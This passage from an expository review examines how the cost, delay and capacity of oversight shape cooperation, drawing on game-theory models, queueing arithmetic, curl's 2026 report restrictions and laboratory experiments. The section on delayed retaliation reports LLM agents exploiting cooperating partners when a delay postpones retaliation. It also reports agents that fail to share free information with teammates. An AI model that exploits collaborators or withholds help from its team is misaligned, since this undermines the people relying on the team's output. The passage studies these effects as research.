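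Small groups are hard to predict for the same reason. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot, but 51% of the random crowds would produce no rioters or only one, because they lacked anyone with a threshold of 0 or anyone with a threshold of 1. Two teams of agents from the same source could therefore break down at quite different fees, so a critical cost measured in one team may not apply to the next.

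Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group's composition, and so more predictable. This is probably because a cascade can continue past a gap in the thresholds if someone occasionally acts before their threshold is reached. In a fee-funded group, such randomness could make an exodus more predictable without making it less likely.

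### When the option to leave helps

Letting players opt out can also rescue cooperation. *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) models groups of five in which each player may pay an entrance fee g to join a public goods game. In the main example, participants contribute 1 or nothing, and each contribution is tripled and shared among the other participants. If everyone joins and contributes, each earns 2 − g. A player who stays out gets 0. An authority has a punishment budget of I per participant, and it divides the total into fines on the defectors.

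When participation is compulsory, universal contribution and universal defection are both stable for any I between 0.2 and 1. A lone defector in a group of five bears the whole penalty of 5I, so an I of 0.2 is enough to cancel the 1 it saves by not contributing. When everyone defects, each bears only I, so I has to reach 1 to cancel the same saving.

When participation is voluntary, any penalty I above 0.2 eventually leads to full cooperation from every starting point. In a population of defectors, participants pay the fee and the fines and get nothing back, so they leave. Once most players are outside, occasional random entries bring together enough cooperators to restart the game, and the penalty then keeps defectors from taking over. If participation were compulsory, removing the second stable outcome would require a penalty five times as large. But when I is only slightly above 0.2, the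 population may swing sharply between cooperation, defection and staying out before it settles.

The critical penalty does not depend on the entrance fee. With I above 0.2, all players eventually cooperate at any fee below 2, and *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) confirms that everyone stays out at a fee of 2 or more. Participation therefore drops straight from 100% to zero, but players lose nothing because the gain from the game has already fallen to zero. Participation also returns at the same fee. In the repeated exchange, by contrast, cooperation failed while both sides were still gaining from it.

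Participants may also have to pay for the penalty system. If the fee is 0.5 + I, where I is the penalty budget, each participant earns about 1.3 when I is just over 0.2, and raising I further only reduces those earnings. At I = 1.5 the fee reaches 2 and everyone leaves the game. The fee per participant doesn't rise when others leave. If participants instead split a fixed total bill, the game would face the same risk of unravelling as the group in the previous example.

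The critical fee is lower if the authority rewards cooperators instead of fining defectors. Rewards produce a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. In Sasaki's equations, with a reward budget of 0.4 per participant, about 36% of participants cooperate and everyone earns about 1.07 before the fee. A fee above that therefore makes everyone leave the game, even though full cooperation would be worth 2 to each participant before any reward.

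Whether players come back to a game that everyone has left depends on what the model assumes about the first to return. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, a returning player who finds no partners pays no fee and does as well as one who stayed out. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020) instead gives players a small positive payoff for leaving. Even the smallest such payoff makes universal defection unstable but universal exit stable, so an exit option can end mutual defection and still leave every agent outside the game. The same holds when players meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations.

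### The cost of keeping links

On a network, each agent plays with its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. If an agent has k links, earns an average of a from each and pays a fee h per link, its total is k(a − h). Agents with many links therefore earn the most when a is larger than h and the least when h is larger than a. Because agents copy high earners, the fee determines whose behaviour spreads.

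Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, compared two kinds of network, each with 5,000 players who had eight links on average. In the first, every player had exactly eight links. The second was scale-free, with a few highly connected hubs. Before the participation fee, two cooperating neighbours earned 1 each, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. The fee made no difference to cooperation in the network where every player had eight links.

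The fee made a large difference on scale-free networks. Below a fee of about 0.24, hubs earned the most, and the network supported more cooperation than the regular one. Cooperation tends to last on hubs because a cooperating hub turns its neighbours into cooperators, which raises its own income. Defection tends not to last there, since a defecting hub turns its neighbours into defectors and is left with nobody to exploit.

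When the fee rose above 0.24, poorly connected players earned more than hubs, and hubs began to copy them. At a fee of 0.3, the scale-free network still had more cooperators than the regular one for values of T up to 1.4. At a fee of 0.6, this was true only for T up to 1.1, and at a fee of 1 the advantage was gone. A fee that is small compared with the gain from cooperation can therefore undo the benefit of hubs.

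Above a fee of about 2, around half the players cooperated regardless of the temptation to defect. Half had started as cooperators, and the least connected players kept their initial strategies, in some cases for more than 300,000 generations, so this result does not show that cooperation recovered. Masuda expects it to decline eventually. A simulation that stopped after 5,000 generations, as these did, could therefore make a very high fee look safer than a moderate one.

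The sharp drop that Miękisz and colleagues found on scale-free networks did not occur on Erdős–Rényi networks, where links connect random pairs of agents and nobody has very many. They explain the difference with a rough calculation. Take a single defector with an average number of links, k, surrounded by cooperators. It earns k(T − h). Its neighbours tend to have more links than average, because a well-connected agent is a neighbour of many others. If a typical neighbour has K links, it earns K(1 − h) − 1, since it gets nothing from the defector. The two payoffs are equal at

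h = (K − kT − 1)/(K − k)

With 10,000 agents and k = 8, K is about 18.4. At T = 1.5 and no fee, the cooperating neighbour earns 17.4 and the defector 12. Each 0.1 increase in the fee lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1.84 but the defector's by only 0.8, so the neighbour's lead disappears at a fee of about 0.52, or 0.21 when T = 1.9. Miękisz and colleagues report good agreement with their simulations but call for a more rigorous analysis. On an Erdős–Rényi network, K is only about k + 1, so the cooperator has no such lead even without a fee.

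*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) follows up this work using a standard type of scale-free network, with 10,000 agents and an average of four links per agent. In each update, an agent compares its total payoff with that of one random neighbour and copies the neighbour with a probability given by the logit rule. One time in a thousand, it does the opposite by mistake.

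At T = 1.1, cooperation was almost complete until the cost of a link neared 0.58. It then dropped abruptly to a much lower level, at which cooperators and defectors coexisted. Equations that track pairs of neighbours gave a critical cost of about 0.59. The rougher formula of Miękisz and colleagues would give 0.73 for the same network, so it is better for explaining why a fee hurts hubs than for predicting when cooperation fails.

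As in the earlier study, populations switched between the two states near the critical cost, and hubs caused the switching. Cooperation thrives around a major hub as long as the hub cooperates. If the hub defects by mistake, its high payoff leads neighbours to copy it, and defection spreads. At low link costs this damage is temporary, because the defecting hub soon runs out of cooperators to exploit and cooperators recover. Near the critical cost, a single hub's change of strategy can move the whole population into the other state.

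The range of costs that produced switching narrowed as the population grew, as it might in a true phase transition like those in magnets. On the scale-free network, however, the average time before a switch did not grow with the number of agents. An infinite population would therefore still leave each state after a finite time, so the researchers conclude that it could not have two lasting states. In an ordinary magnet below its critical temperature, by contrast, the two directions of magnetisation are separate phases because the time between spontaneous reversals grows with the size of the magnet, and an infinite magnet would never reverse.

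The drop is still sharp in any finite population, but a larger population doesn't protect cooperation near the critical cost. With one mistake per thousand updates and about one update per agent per round, each hub makes a mistake about once every thousand rounds, whether the network has a thousand agents or a million. Making the hubs more reliable would probably do more to protect cooperation than adding agents. Because of the switching, a collapse near the critical cost can also reverse without any change in the fee. It is still unclear whether cooperation fails and returns at different costs, because the simulations started from random mixtures instead of raising the cost slowly and then lowering it.

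Starting from random mixtures can mislead about why cooperation fails. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, varied the temptation T on two networks in which each of 10,000 agents had eight links, so a link fee would have had no effect on either. On a square grid, cooperation fell from 43% at T = 1.60 to 21% at 1.65 and about 0.02% at 1.67. On a random network, it declined steadily from about 92% at T = 1.10 to 19% at 1.45. The pattern of links alone determined whether cooperation dropped sharply or declined gradually.

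On the grid, solid blocks of at least three by three cooperators could survive at temptations well above the level where cooperation collapsed. The smaller, less stable clusters that dominate just below that level disappeared, and large blocks rarely formed from a random start. A population that already contained large blocks would have kept some cooperation at the same temptation.

All of these network models keep the links fixed. Masuda points out that at high fees, agents who could cut their links would end up alone. Hubs pay the most in total, so they might be the first to cut links, which would remove the hubs that sustain cooperation at low fees.

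## Delay and limited reviewing capacity

A verification step can disrupt cooperation even when nobody charges for it, because everyone has to wait if work arrives almost as fast as the reviewer can check it. The queue and enforcement calculations below use illustrative numbers that do not describe any real system.

### A reviewer close to full capacity

Suppose one reviewer can review an average of 10 items an hour from a single queue. Items arrive independently and at random, at an average rate of *a* per hour, and review times also vary at random. The long-run average time from submission to the end of the review is 1/(10 − *a*) hours, a standard result in queueing theory.

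| Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | Total delay caused by one more item |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |

The last column includes the extra item's own time and the time it adds for others. At 9 arrivals an hour, a submitter bears only about one of the 10 hours its item adds. Submitting trivial work can therefore benefit the individual while harming the group, as defecting does in the public goods game. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists such congestion among the drawbacks of large agent systems.

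The delay rises steeply but continuously as arrivals approach 10 an hour. Each arrival rate below 10 has one long-run average delay, which the queue approaches whether it starts empty or full. At 10.5 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by about 12 items a day. If arrivals then fall to 9 an hour, a backlog of 100 items takes about 100 hours to clear. The lingering delay can look like hysteresis, but it lasts only until the backlog clears.

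Delays in a queue near its limit also take a long time to reach their eventual length. The queue takes roughly nine hours to settle at 8 arrivals an hour, but about 4,000 hours, or more than five months, at 9.9. In a one-week trial at 9.9 that began with an empty queue, delays would usually be well below 10 hours.

### When agents react to the delay

A second stable state requires feedback, which resubmission can provide. Suppose agents send one duplicate an hour for every hour of average delay, up to four an hour, and each duplicate takes as long to review as an original. With 7.5 originals an hour, a delay of 30 minutes produces half a duplicate an hour. Total arrivals are then 8 an hour, which keeps the delay at 30 minutes. But if the delay exceeds two hours, the duplicates lengthen it, which produces more duplicates, and the backlog grows without limit.

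| Originals per hour | Normal delay | Delay beyond which the queue does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 14 minutes | none |
| 6.5 | 19 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 7.5 | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| 8 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| above 8 | no stable delay | |

The two delays meet in a fold at 8 originals an hour, even though the reviewer can handle 10 items an hour. Once the backlog is out of control, the queue recovers by itself only if originals fall below 5.75 an hour. Discarding the backlog would also restore the queue, as long as originals stayed below 8 an hour.

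A reaction causes a jump only if it is strong enough. At an average delay of W hours, one more arrival per hour lengthens the delay by about W² hours. If each hour of delay produces k extra arrivals per hour, the queue keeps growing when kW² exceeds 1. In the example, this happens once the delay passes one hour. If agents sent a quarter as many duplicates, it would happen once the delay passed two hours.

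This calculation assumes that agents react to a long-run average, such as a published waiting time. At 8 arrivals an hour, the system holds 20 or more items, enough for a two-hour wait, about 1% of the time. If agents reacted to the current queue instead, a chance backlog would eventually set off a runaway.

When agents leave the queue, those who remain wait less, whereas members who left the group with a fixed bill made the others pay more. The queue therefore has only one outcome. Suppose agents want to submit 11 items an hour, more than the reviewer can handle, and each hour of average delay reduces submissions by one an hour. The delay settles at about 1.6 hours, with 9.4 submissions an hour remaining. Cooperation may still suffer if careful agents are the first to leave.

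Skipping review shortens the queue only if each skipped item later creates, on average, fewer than one repair job for the same reviewer. If each skipped item creates two repair jobs, skipping it adds a net one item to the queue.

### Enforcement that runs out of time

Limited capacity can also end cooperation even when nobody has to wait for a review. In the earlier inspection example, checking 25% of the time was enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a reviewer spot-checks as many submissions as time allows and lets the rest through. An honest submission takes 6 minutes to check, while a dishonest one takes 24 because the reviewer has to document the violation.

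If everyone is honest, the reviewer makes 10 checks an hour, enough to cover 25% of 40 submissions. If everyone cheats, it makes only 2.5, enough to cover 25% of 10 submissions. Universal honesty and universal cheating are therefore both stable between 10 and 40 submissions an hour. Honesty fails when the workload rises to 40 submissions an hour and returns only when it falls below 10.

The two thresholds differ only because dishonest items take longer to check than honest ones. If both took equally long, agents would still switch abruptly, but they would switch back at the same workload.

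### How curl restricted its submissions

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, ran short of reviewing time in 2026. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of April 11 that security reports were arriving at a little over twice the previous year's rate. Most reporters had used AI, and their reports were of high quality, although many described ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. In January, the project had announced the end of its cash rewards for reports.

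In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3, after about four months of "huge pressure". The ordinary bug tracker stayed open, and customers with paid support contracts kept their service. Stenberg reported in the *Daniel's week* email of June 20, 2026 that a few other projects, including libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint, had decided to do the same.

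Only seven reports arrived in the first week after the maintainers reopened, one of them a confirmed vulnerability, according to the *Daniel's week* email of August 8, 2026. The maintainers had feared an avalanche. The April email also reported seven in a week. At that rate, the closure of almost five weeks would have held back more than 30 reports, so most of them did not arrive in the first week.

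The relief was brief, and the team had to pause its assessments again a few days before the September release, according to the *Daniel's week* email of September 5, 2026. From October 26, curl required reporters to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, a change Stenberg attributed entirely to the continuing "avalanche" of reports. Public handling does not reduce the work per report, but Stenberg hopes it will spread that work among more people. However, it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws.

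Stenberg also writes that when curl publishes fixes, researchers use AI to search them for omissions and similar mistakes, which leads to more reports. If each completed review brought in 0.2 new reports on average, 8 original reports an hour would fully occupy a reviewer who can handle 10. This feedback multiplies the load but does not create a second stable state, because the number of new reports per review does not depend on the delay.

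The curl maintainers chose the date on which submissions stopped, so the abrupt closure is not evidence of a fold. It does show that reviewing load can make a project restrict useful contributions, even when there is no fee and most reports are competent.

### The Freezing Equilibrium

Orban (2026), in *Civilizational Metamaterials*, conjectures that institutions could stop acting altogether if AI systems produced claims faster than people could verify them. An agent receives a claim that is true with probability p. Acting on a true claim earns U, acting on a false one loses L, and verifying a claim first costs C. The expected payoffs are:

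- pU − (1 − p)L for acting without verification
- pU − C for verifying first
- 0 for waiting

Waiting is best when both C and (1 − p)L exceed pU. Orban calls the outcome in which everyone waits the Freezing Equilibrium.

Suppose U = 10, L = 20, and 60% of claims are true. Agents verify claims as long as this costs less than 6, then abruptly stop acting. If 80% are true, they verify up to a cost of 4 and act without verification above that. High verification costs can therefore lead agents either to stop acting or to act on unverified claims, depending on how trustworthy the claims are.

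These payoffs do not depend on what other agents do, so the freeze happens when one agent's inequality fails, and it ends as soon as the cost of verification falls again. A lasting freeze would need feedback. For instance, honest applicants might give up because nobody acted on their claims, which would lower p. Orban assumes that p falls as AI output outpaces verification, but does not model this kind of feedback.

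In Orban's main example, a hypothetical agency's permit applications rise from 200 to 2,000 a year. Each still takes about 40 hours to verify, so the example illustrates a shortage of capacity better than a rising cost per check. Orban proposes a 12-week trial with 20 grant-review panels but reports no data. Orban also predicts that recovery after removing safeguards would take more than three times as long as adopting them, but calls this the paper's weakest analogy with physics. The Freezing Equilibrium is therefore a conjecture about institutions, although the individual threshold follows from the payoffs.

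### Delayed retaliation between language models

Delay can also protect cheats from retaliation. In the repeated exchange without a fee, agents with a patience of 0.8 can sustain cooperation if a cheat can exploit its partner for four rounds before the partner leaves, but not if it can do so for five.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested delays of up to 20 seconds in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents chose an action every second for 60 seconds, and each choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after the delay. The researchers told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own rewards, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

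For both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. Most of the difference came from periods in which one agent cooperated while the other exploited it.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the curve by two opposing effects. A moderate delay postpones retaliation. This makes defection more tempting, and the agents fall into cycles of exploitation and counter-exploitation. A longer delay makes defection even more tempting, but also slows these cycles. A simple simulation reproduced the U-shape with agents that usually played tit-for-tat and otherwise defected, doing so more often as the delay grew.

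The experiment's design may partly explain why cooperation recovered at long delays. The agents' history covered only the past 15 seconds, so at a delay of 20 seconds, an agent's own defection would have dropped out of its history before the other agent's retaliation appeared. The researchers also measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds, which left little time for repeated retaliation. They ran ten trials per delay, all with both agents set to be highly agreeable. The experiment shows that delay can affect cooperation even when there is no fee, but it did not include a reviewer or test whether cooperation depended on its starting level.

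### Losses from coordination alone

Teams can also perform badly without any oversight. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut gave language-model agents tasks that required information held by their teammates. The researchers let the agents request and send information for free and told them to maximise the group's revenue. They then increased the number of agents from 10 to 20.

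They report that when teams grew from 10 agents to 20, pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini and from 89.6% to 20.4% for DeepSeek-R1. These falls are exaggerated because the two sets of figures measure different things. The 10-agent figures are the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had the necessary information, while the 20-agent figures are completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for the whole team. Dividing the number of tasks completed by 10 agents by the corresponding maximum of 200 gives a fairer comparison.

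| Model | Share of maximum output, 10 agents | Share of maximum output, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0% | 50.9% |
| o3-mini | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 20.4% |
| o3 | 17.2% | 18.4% |

Most models became less efficient, but only DeepSeek-R1's share fell by half, and its results varied widely between runs. Two team sizes cannot show whether the decline is gradual or sudden.

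Coordination losses can also occur when agents are able to help each other but don't. When Yadav and colleagues automated the answers to requests, o3's output rose from 17% to 95% of the maximum. When they automated the requests instead, its output was 15%. The model could do the work but often failed to share information, even though it lost nothing by sharing.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance drops when two agents have to work together. They gave one agent all the information needed for a puzzle, then split the same information between two copies of the same model. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's score. Across 32 tasks and 11 models, the weakest models lost about half their solo performance, while stronger models lost less.

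The researchers traced failures to four stages of the conversation:

1. Grounding: an agent states something that neither agent's information supports.
2. Querying: neither agent asks the other for a specific missing fact.
3. Integration: the agents do not combine their information before deciding.
4. Re-derivation: the agent receiving an answer accepts it without working through it again.

About two-thirds of failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages. Instructions addressing all four stages recovered about 38% of the loss. Without the instruction to re-derive answers, they recovered only about 10%, so these pairs were checking too little rather than too much.

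A designer can separate coordination losses from the cost of oversight by comparing four setups. Suppose a single agent scores 90%, an unmonitored team 70%, a team with free and immediate checks 80%, and the same team with realistic costs and delays 65%. Coordination then lowers the score by 20 points, checking raises it by 10, and the costs and delays of checking lower it by 15. A designer who compared only the first and last scores would wrongly attribute the entire 25-point loss to oversight.

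## Experiments with people

In laboratory experiments, people usually contribute less when punishing free riders becomes more expensive. It is much harder to tell whether cooperation fails at a critical cost, because most experiments compare only two to five prices for punishment.

### Four prices for a fine

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, had 120 people play a public goods game for ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. After seeing the contributions, players could pay one token to remove 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from another member, depending on the version of the game, so removing one token cost between 0.25 and 1 token. A fifth version had no punishment. Six groups played each version.

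| Price of a one-token fine | Contribution, rounds 6–10 | Lost to punishment per player per round | Earnings per round, all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17.9 | 2.1 | 28.1 |
| 0.33 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 26.2 |
| 0.50 | 11.4 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| 1.00 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| No punishment | 1.9 | 0 | 22.8 |

The losses include both the fines and what punishers paid to impose them.

These averages look like a slope or a step depending on how one plots them. Contributions rise in almost a straight line as the number of tokens a punisher removes goes from zero to three, and then level off. When plotted against the price of a fine, they stay high up to 0.33, fall by a third by 0.5, and then decline more slowly.

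Much of the decline in the average came from more groups failing to cooperate, rather than from every group contributing slightly less. At a price of 1, four groups contributed 4.5 tokens or less in the second half of the game, while the other two contributed at least 14. At 0.5, the groups ranged from 3.75 tokens to the full 20. At the two lowest prices, ten of the twelve groups contributed at least 17.5. Either bistability or differences in the groups' critical costs would produce this pattern, and six groups at each price are too few to tell which is responsible.

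Contributions in the first round did not differ significantly between punishment prices. They then fell in groups that paid the highest price or could not punish, stayed roughly level at a price of 0.5, and rose at the two lowest prices. This divergence from similar starting points is consistent with feedback. A free rider who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. To cancel that gain through punishment, the other three members must each pay 4 tokens at a price of 1, but only 1 token at a price of 0.25.

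Ten rounds may also be too few to show where each group would have settled. A group whose cooperation was still declining in round ten counts as a partial success in the averages, even if it would have stopped cooperating entirely by round twenty.

### What individuals will pay to punish

In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) had 216 subjects play five rounds in groups of three. Subjects never met the same person twice, so punishing someone could not improve that person's later behaviour towards them. In each round, every player privately received a random price, from zero to $1.20, for removing one experimental dollar from another group member.

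| Price of removing $1 | Average amount removed from each other member | Average spending per other member |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $1.95 | $0.10 |
| $0.10 | $1.62 | $0.16 |
| $0.60 | $0.49 | $0.29 |
| $1.20 | $0.38 | $0.46 |

When punishment was free, players removed an average of more than $3. Demand for punishment fell quickly at low prices and more slowly at high ones, but it never reached zero. Some players punished even when it cost them more than it cost the target.

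Players spent more on punishment as its price rose, although they bought less of it. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups similarly spent a total of 300 tokens on punishment when each token removed only one from the punished player, but 102 when each removed four. More free riding at the high price also contributed to this difference. Spending on oversight can therefore rise while enforcement weakens.

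Cooperation could still break down sharply despite this smooth demand for punishment. Agents in the noisy minimal model also respond smoothly to payoffs, but cooperation jumps because each agent's choice changes what the others earn. Anderson and Putterman's design largely removed this feedback, since players changed partners every round and did not know what punishment cost the others. Contributions started at about 70% and declined only slightly.

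The average may also hide sharper decisions by individual players, who may each have stopped punishing at a different price. About a quarter of the players never punished anyone, even when it was free or cheap.

### When contributions rise but earnings fall

Punishment can raise contributions without making anyone better off. At a price of 1, Nikiforakis and Normann's groups contributed an average of 8.1 tokens over the ten rounds, compared with 4.7 in groups that could not punish. The groups that could punish still earned slightly less, because the fines and the cost of imposing them exceeded the gain from higher contributions.

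In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the cost of punishing and the size of the fine imposed on the target. Cooperation lasted only when punishing was cheap and the fine was large. But earnings were lowest under those conditions, because punishment destroyed more than the extra cooperation produced. Nikiforakis and Normann, by contrast, found the highest earnings where punishment was cheapest.

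Whether punishment raises earnings overall may depend partly on how long the experiment runs. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that peer punishment often lowers earnings, but that earnings tend to rise during an experiment as cooperation improves and fewer people need punishing. In Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, cumulative earnings overtook those of groups without punishment in round four at a price of 0.25, in round seven at 0.33, and only in the last two rounds at 0.5. At a price of 1, they never did. A short trial could therefore lead people to reject a form of oversight that would have produced a net gain over a longer period.

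Cheap punishment can also encourage people to punish too much. Nikiforakis and Normann report that the cheapest of the three price ranges in Anderson and Putterman's experiment produced the highest contributions but the lowest efficiency. Partners changed every round, so punishers could not benefit from any improvement in the people they had fined.

Egas and Riedl summarise the effect of punishment on cooperation in a single number, the level of free riding that goes unpunished. If people tolerate slightly larger shortfalls in contributions when punishing is more expensive, and free riders adjust to what others tolerate, contributions could decline gradually. They would fall further if contributors responded to the free riding by giving less.

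How much punishment helps also depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, studied 116 students in Valencia, in a region where earlier experiments had found that free riders often punish contributors. Groups of four played 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Punishment substantially raised both contributions and earnings when the return depended on the lowest contribution, but helped little when it depended on the total. Players also punished less when the return depended on the lowest contribution.

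In the game where payoffs depend on the lowest contribution, a low contributor gains nothing from what others give above that level. Any common level of contribution is an equilibrium, so a group can be stuck at a low level even though nobody would gain by free riding at a higher one. Punishment can then help members coordinate on a higher level, without having to outweigh a constant incentive to free ride. A critical price measured in one kind of task may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

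### A standing cost across generations

In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) followed chains of groups in which each group of ten passed its experience on to the next. In one experiment, players left written advice for their successors. In the other, some players took part again. Every group played ten rounds, and its members could send one another anonymous messages.

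Each player could contribute up to 50 cents a round to a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. Players also decided whether to punish. Punishing cost 0, 1, 2 or 5 cents, depending on the chain, and imposed a 10-cent fine on everyone who contributed less than a minimum the punisher had set. Punishers paid before seeing the contributions, so they bore the cost even if no one was fined.

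A player who withheld 50 cents gained 40 cents overall, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain. In the last three generations of each chain, the number of punishers averaged 8.2 when punishing was free, 4.2 when it cost 1 cent, 1.0 at 2 cents, and 2.6 at 5 cents. The average therefore fell below the four needed for deterrence somewhere between a cost of 1 and 2 cents, at least in these chains.

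Two cents is only 4% of the 50 cents that each player gained per round when everyone contributed. A punisher who turned one free rider into a full contributor would get 10 cents a round in return. But a single punisher in a group of ten can seldom count on changing a free rider's behavior.

Contributions held up better than punishment. In the experiment with returning players, contributions fell at first when punishing cost 2 cents, but they rose again after three or four generations and remained relatively high, although few people punished. They ended at a relatively low level, after nine generations, only when punishing cost 5 cents. This resembles the models in which punishers disappear before cooperation does. Messages probably also helped sustain contributions, since an earlier experiment by Baum and colleagues found that messages raised contributions substantially even without punishment.

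The chains also provide a rough test of whether the starting point matters. Two of the four 1-cent chains began with either strong advice to punish or two generations in which punishment was free. Punishment still fell to a low level in all four chains, then recovered to about four or five punishers, so there is no sign that different starting points lead to different lasting outcomes at that cost. Strong initial advice did not sustain punishment at 5 cents either.

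Baum and Richerson also made punishment free at the end of two of the 2-cent chains. Punishment remained low in the first free generation, which included five returning players who neither punished nor recommended it, but jumped in the next. Experience of the old cost therefore seems to have delayed the rise in punishment but not prevented it. However, contributions were already relatively high before the change, so these chains did not test whether cheaper oversight can revive cooperation after a collapse.

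In the experiment with written advice, players in both 1-cent chains earned more than those in the chain with free punishment, who often fined free riders more than necessary. A small standing cost may improve results by discouraging excessive punishment.

The experiment had only eleven chains, one to four at each cost, and some changed direction late. In one 5-cent chain, a run of free riding raised the number of punishers to about four for three generations before the number fell again. If the chain had ended during those generations, an observer could have concluded that punishment was affordable at 5 cents.

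### Paying for an institution

In the final game of Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, players spent ten rounds without fines on second-order free riders, then 15 rounds with them. Players could also stay out of the common project and receive a guaranteed €0.40 a round. Few players paid for the police at first. With the additional fines in place, a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds when the police were the only form of punishment, and in 87.5% when players could also punish individually.

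Cooperation was high under pool punishment with the additional fines, but average earnings were about €0.51 a round, compared with as much as €0.79 under peer punishment. The fines kept people paying for pool punishment even though it cost them more than peer punishment.

If everyone contributed and paid the €0.50 fee, each player would earn €0.55, only €0.15 more than by staying out. With a fee above €0.65, players would earn more by staying out than by joining a group in which everyone contributed. Traulsen and colleagues tested only one fee, so their results cannot show whether players would leave suddenly near €0.65 or gradually at lower fees.

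Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2011), in *State or Nature?*, let groups vote between peer punishment and a formal scheme that automatically fined members. Players who chose the formal scheme also voted on its rules. The scheme was free in some sessions and had a fixed administrative cost in others.

The formal scheme was popular and efficient when it was free. When it had a fixed cost, peer punishment was often more popular and more efficient. Most players voted for peer punishment even when the formal scheme cost as little as a quarter of the gain from replacing complete free riding with full cooperation. Standard theory predicts that selfish players would choose the formal scheme at any cost below the whole gain, because it also predicts that peer punishment would achieve nothing.

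The players' choice makes sense if they expect peer punishment to work reasonably well. Suppose peer punishment would deliver 80% of the possible gain after costs. A formal scheme that guaranteed full cooperation would then be worth at most the remaining 20%, so a fee of 25% would be too high. The critical cost of an institution therefore depends on how well people can cooperate without it. A group may abandon formal oversight as soon as its cost exceeds that limit but continue to cooperate.

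Majority voting can also turn a gradual change of opinion into a sudden change of institution. If support for a formal scheme falls from 51% to 49% as its cost rises, the scheme disappears although only a few people have changed their minds. Kamei and colleagues compared a free scheme with a costly one, so their results do not show at what cost support would fall below half.

A group could pay punishers instead of charging them, but this has its own risk. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* tested a game with 950 participants in which one player chose whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another. A third player could deduct $5 or $10 from the first player, whatever that player had chosen. In some versions, the first player knew that the third would receive a bonus for punishing.

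Cooperation became less stable when punishment was profitable. This is probably because a paid punisher gains by fining generous players as well as selfish ones, so sharing gives players less protection from fines. In the minimal model, a large enough subsidy for monitors restores cooperation, but that model assumes monitors punish only defectors.

### When removing a fine does not restore behaviour

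The best-known evidence that a penalty can affect people's behaviour after it is removed comes from day-care centres. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness rose to about double its earlier level. The centres removed the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed at the higher level.

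One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. In terms of the minimal model, the fine added a small penalty for defecting but removed a larger personal reason to cooperate, which did not return when the fine ended.

With no fine in place, the same centres had different levels of lateness before and after the experiment. Hysteresis requires this kind of history dependence. But the observations ended about four weeks after the fine was removed, so lateness might have declined later. The study also tested only one fine, and a much larger one might have made parents punctual. It therefore shows that lateness had not returned to its original level when the observations ended, but it does not identify a critical cost.

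Control can also reduce effort when it involves no fine. In Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), an agent with 120 points chose how many to give up, and a principal received two points for each. The principal could either impose a minimum or leave the choice open. When that minimum was 10, agents gave up an average of 17.5 points if the principal imposed it and 23.0 if the principal left the choice open.

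Later evidence suggests that this effect is often smaller. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with several groups of students and again found that control discouraged some agents, but usually not enough to make control unprofitable for the principal. The effect seems to be real, but its size varies too much to assume that monitoring will backfire.

Incentives can also weaken group members' oversight of each other. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier combined monetary incentives to contribute with peer punishment. Group members punished free riders less harshly when these incentives were present, and average contributions were no higher. A manager who added such incentives might therefore pay for cooperation that peer pressure was already producing.

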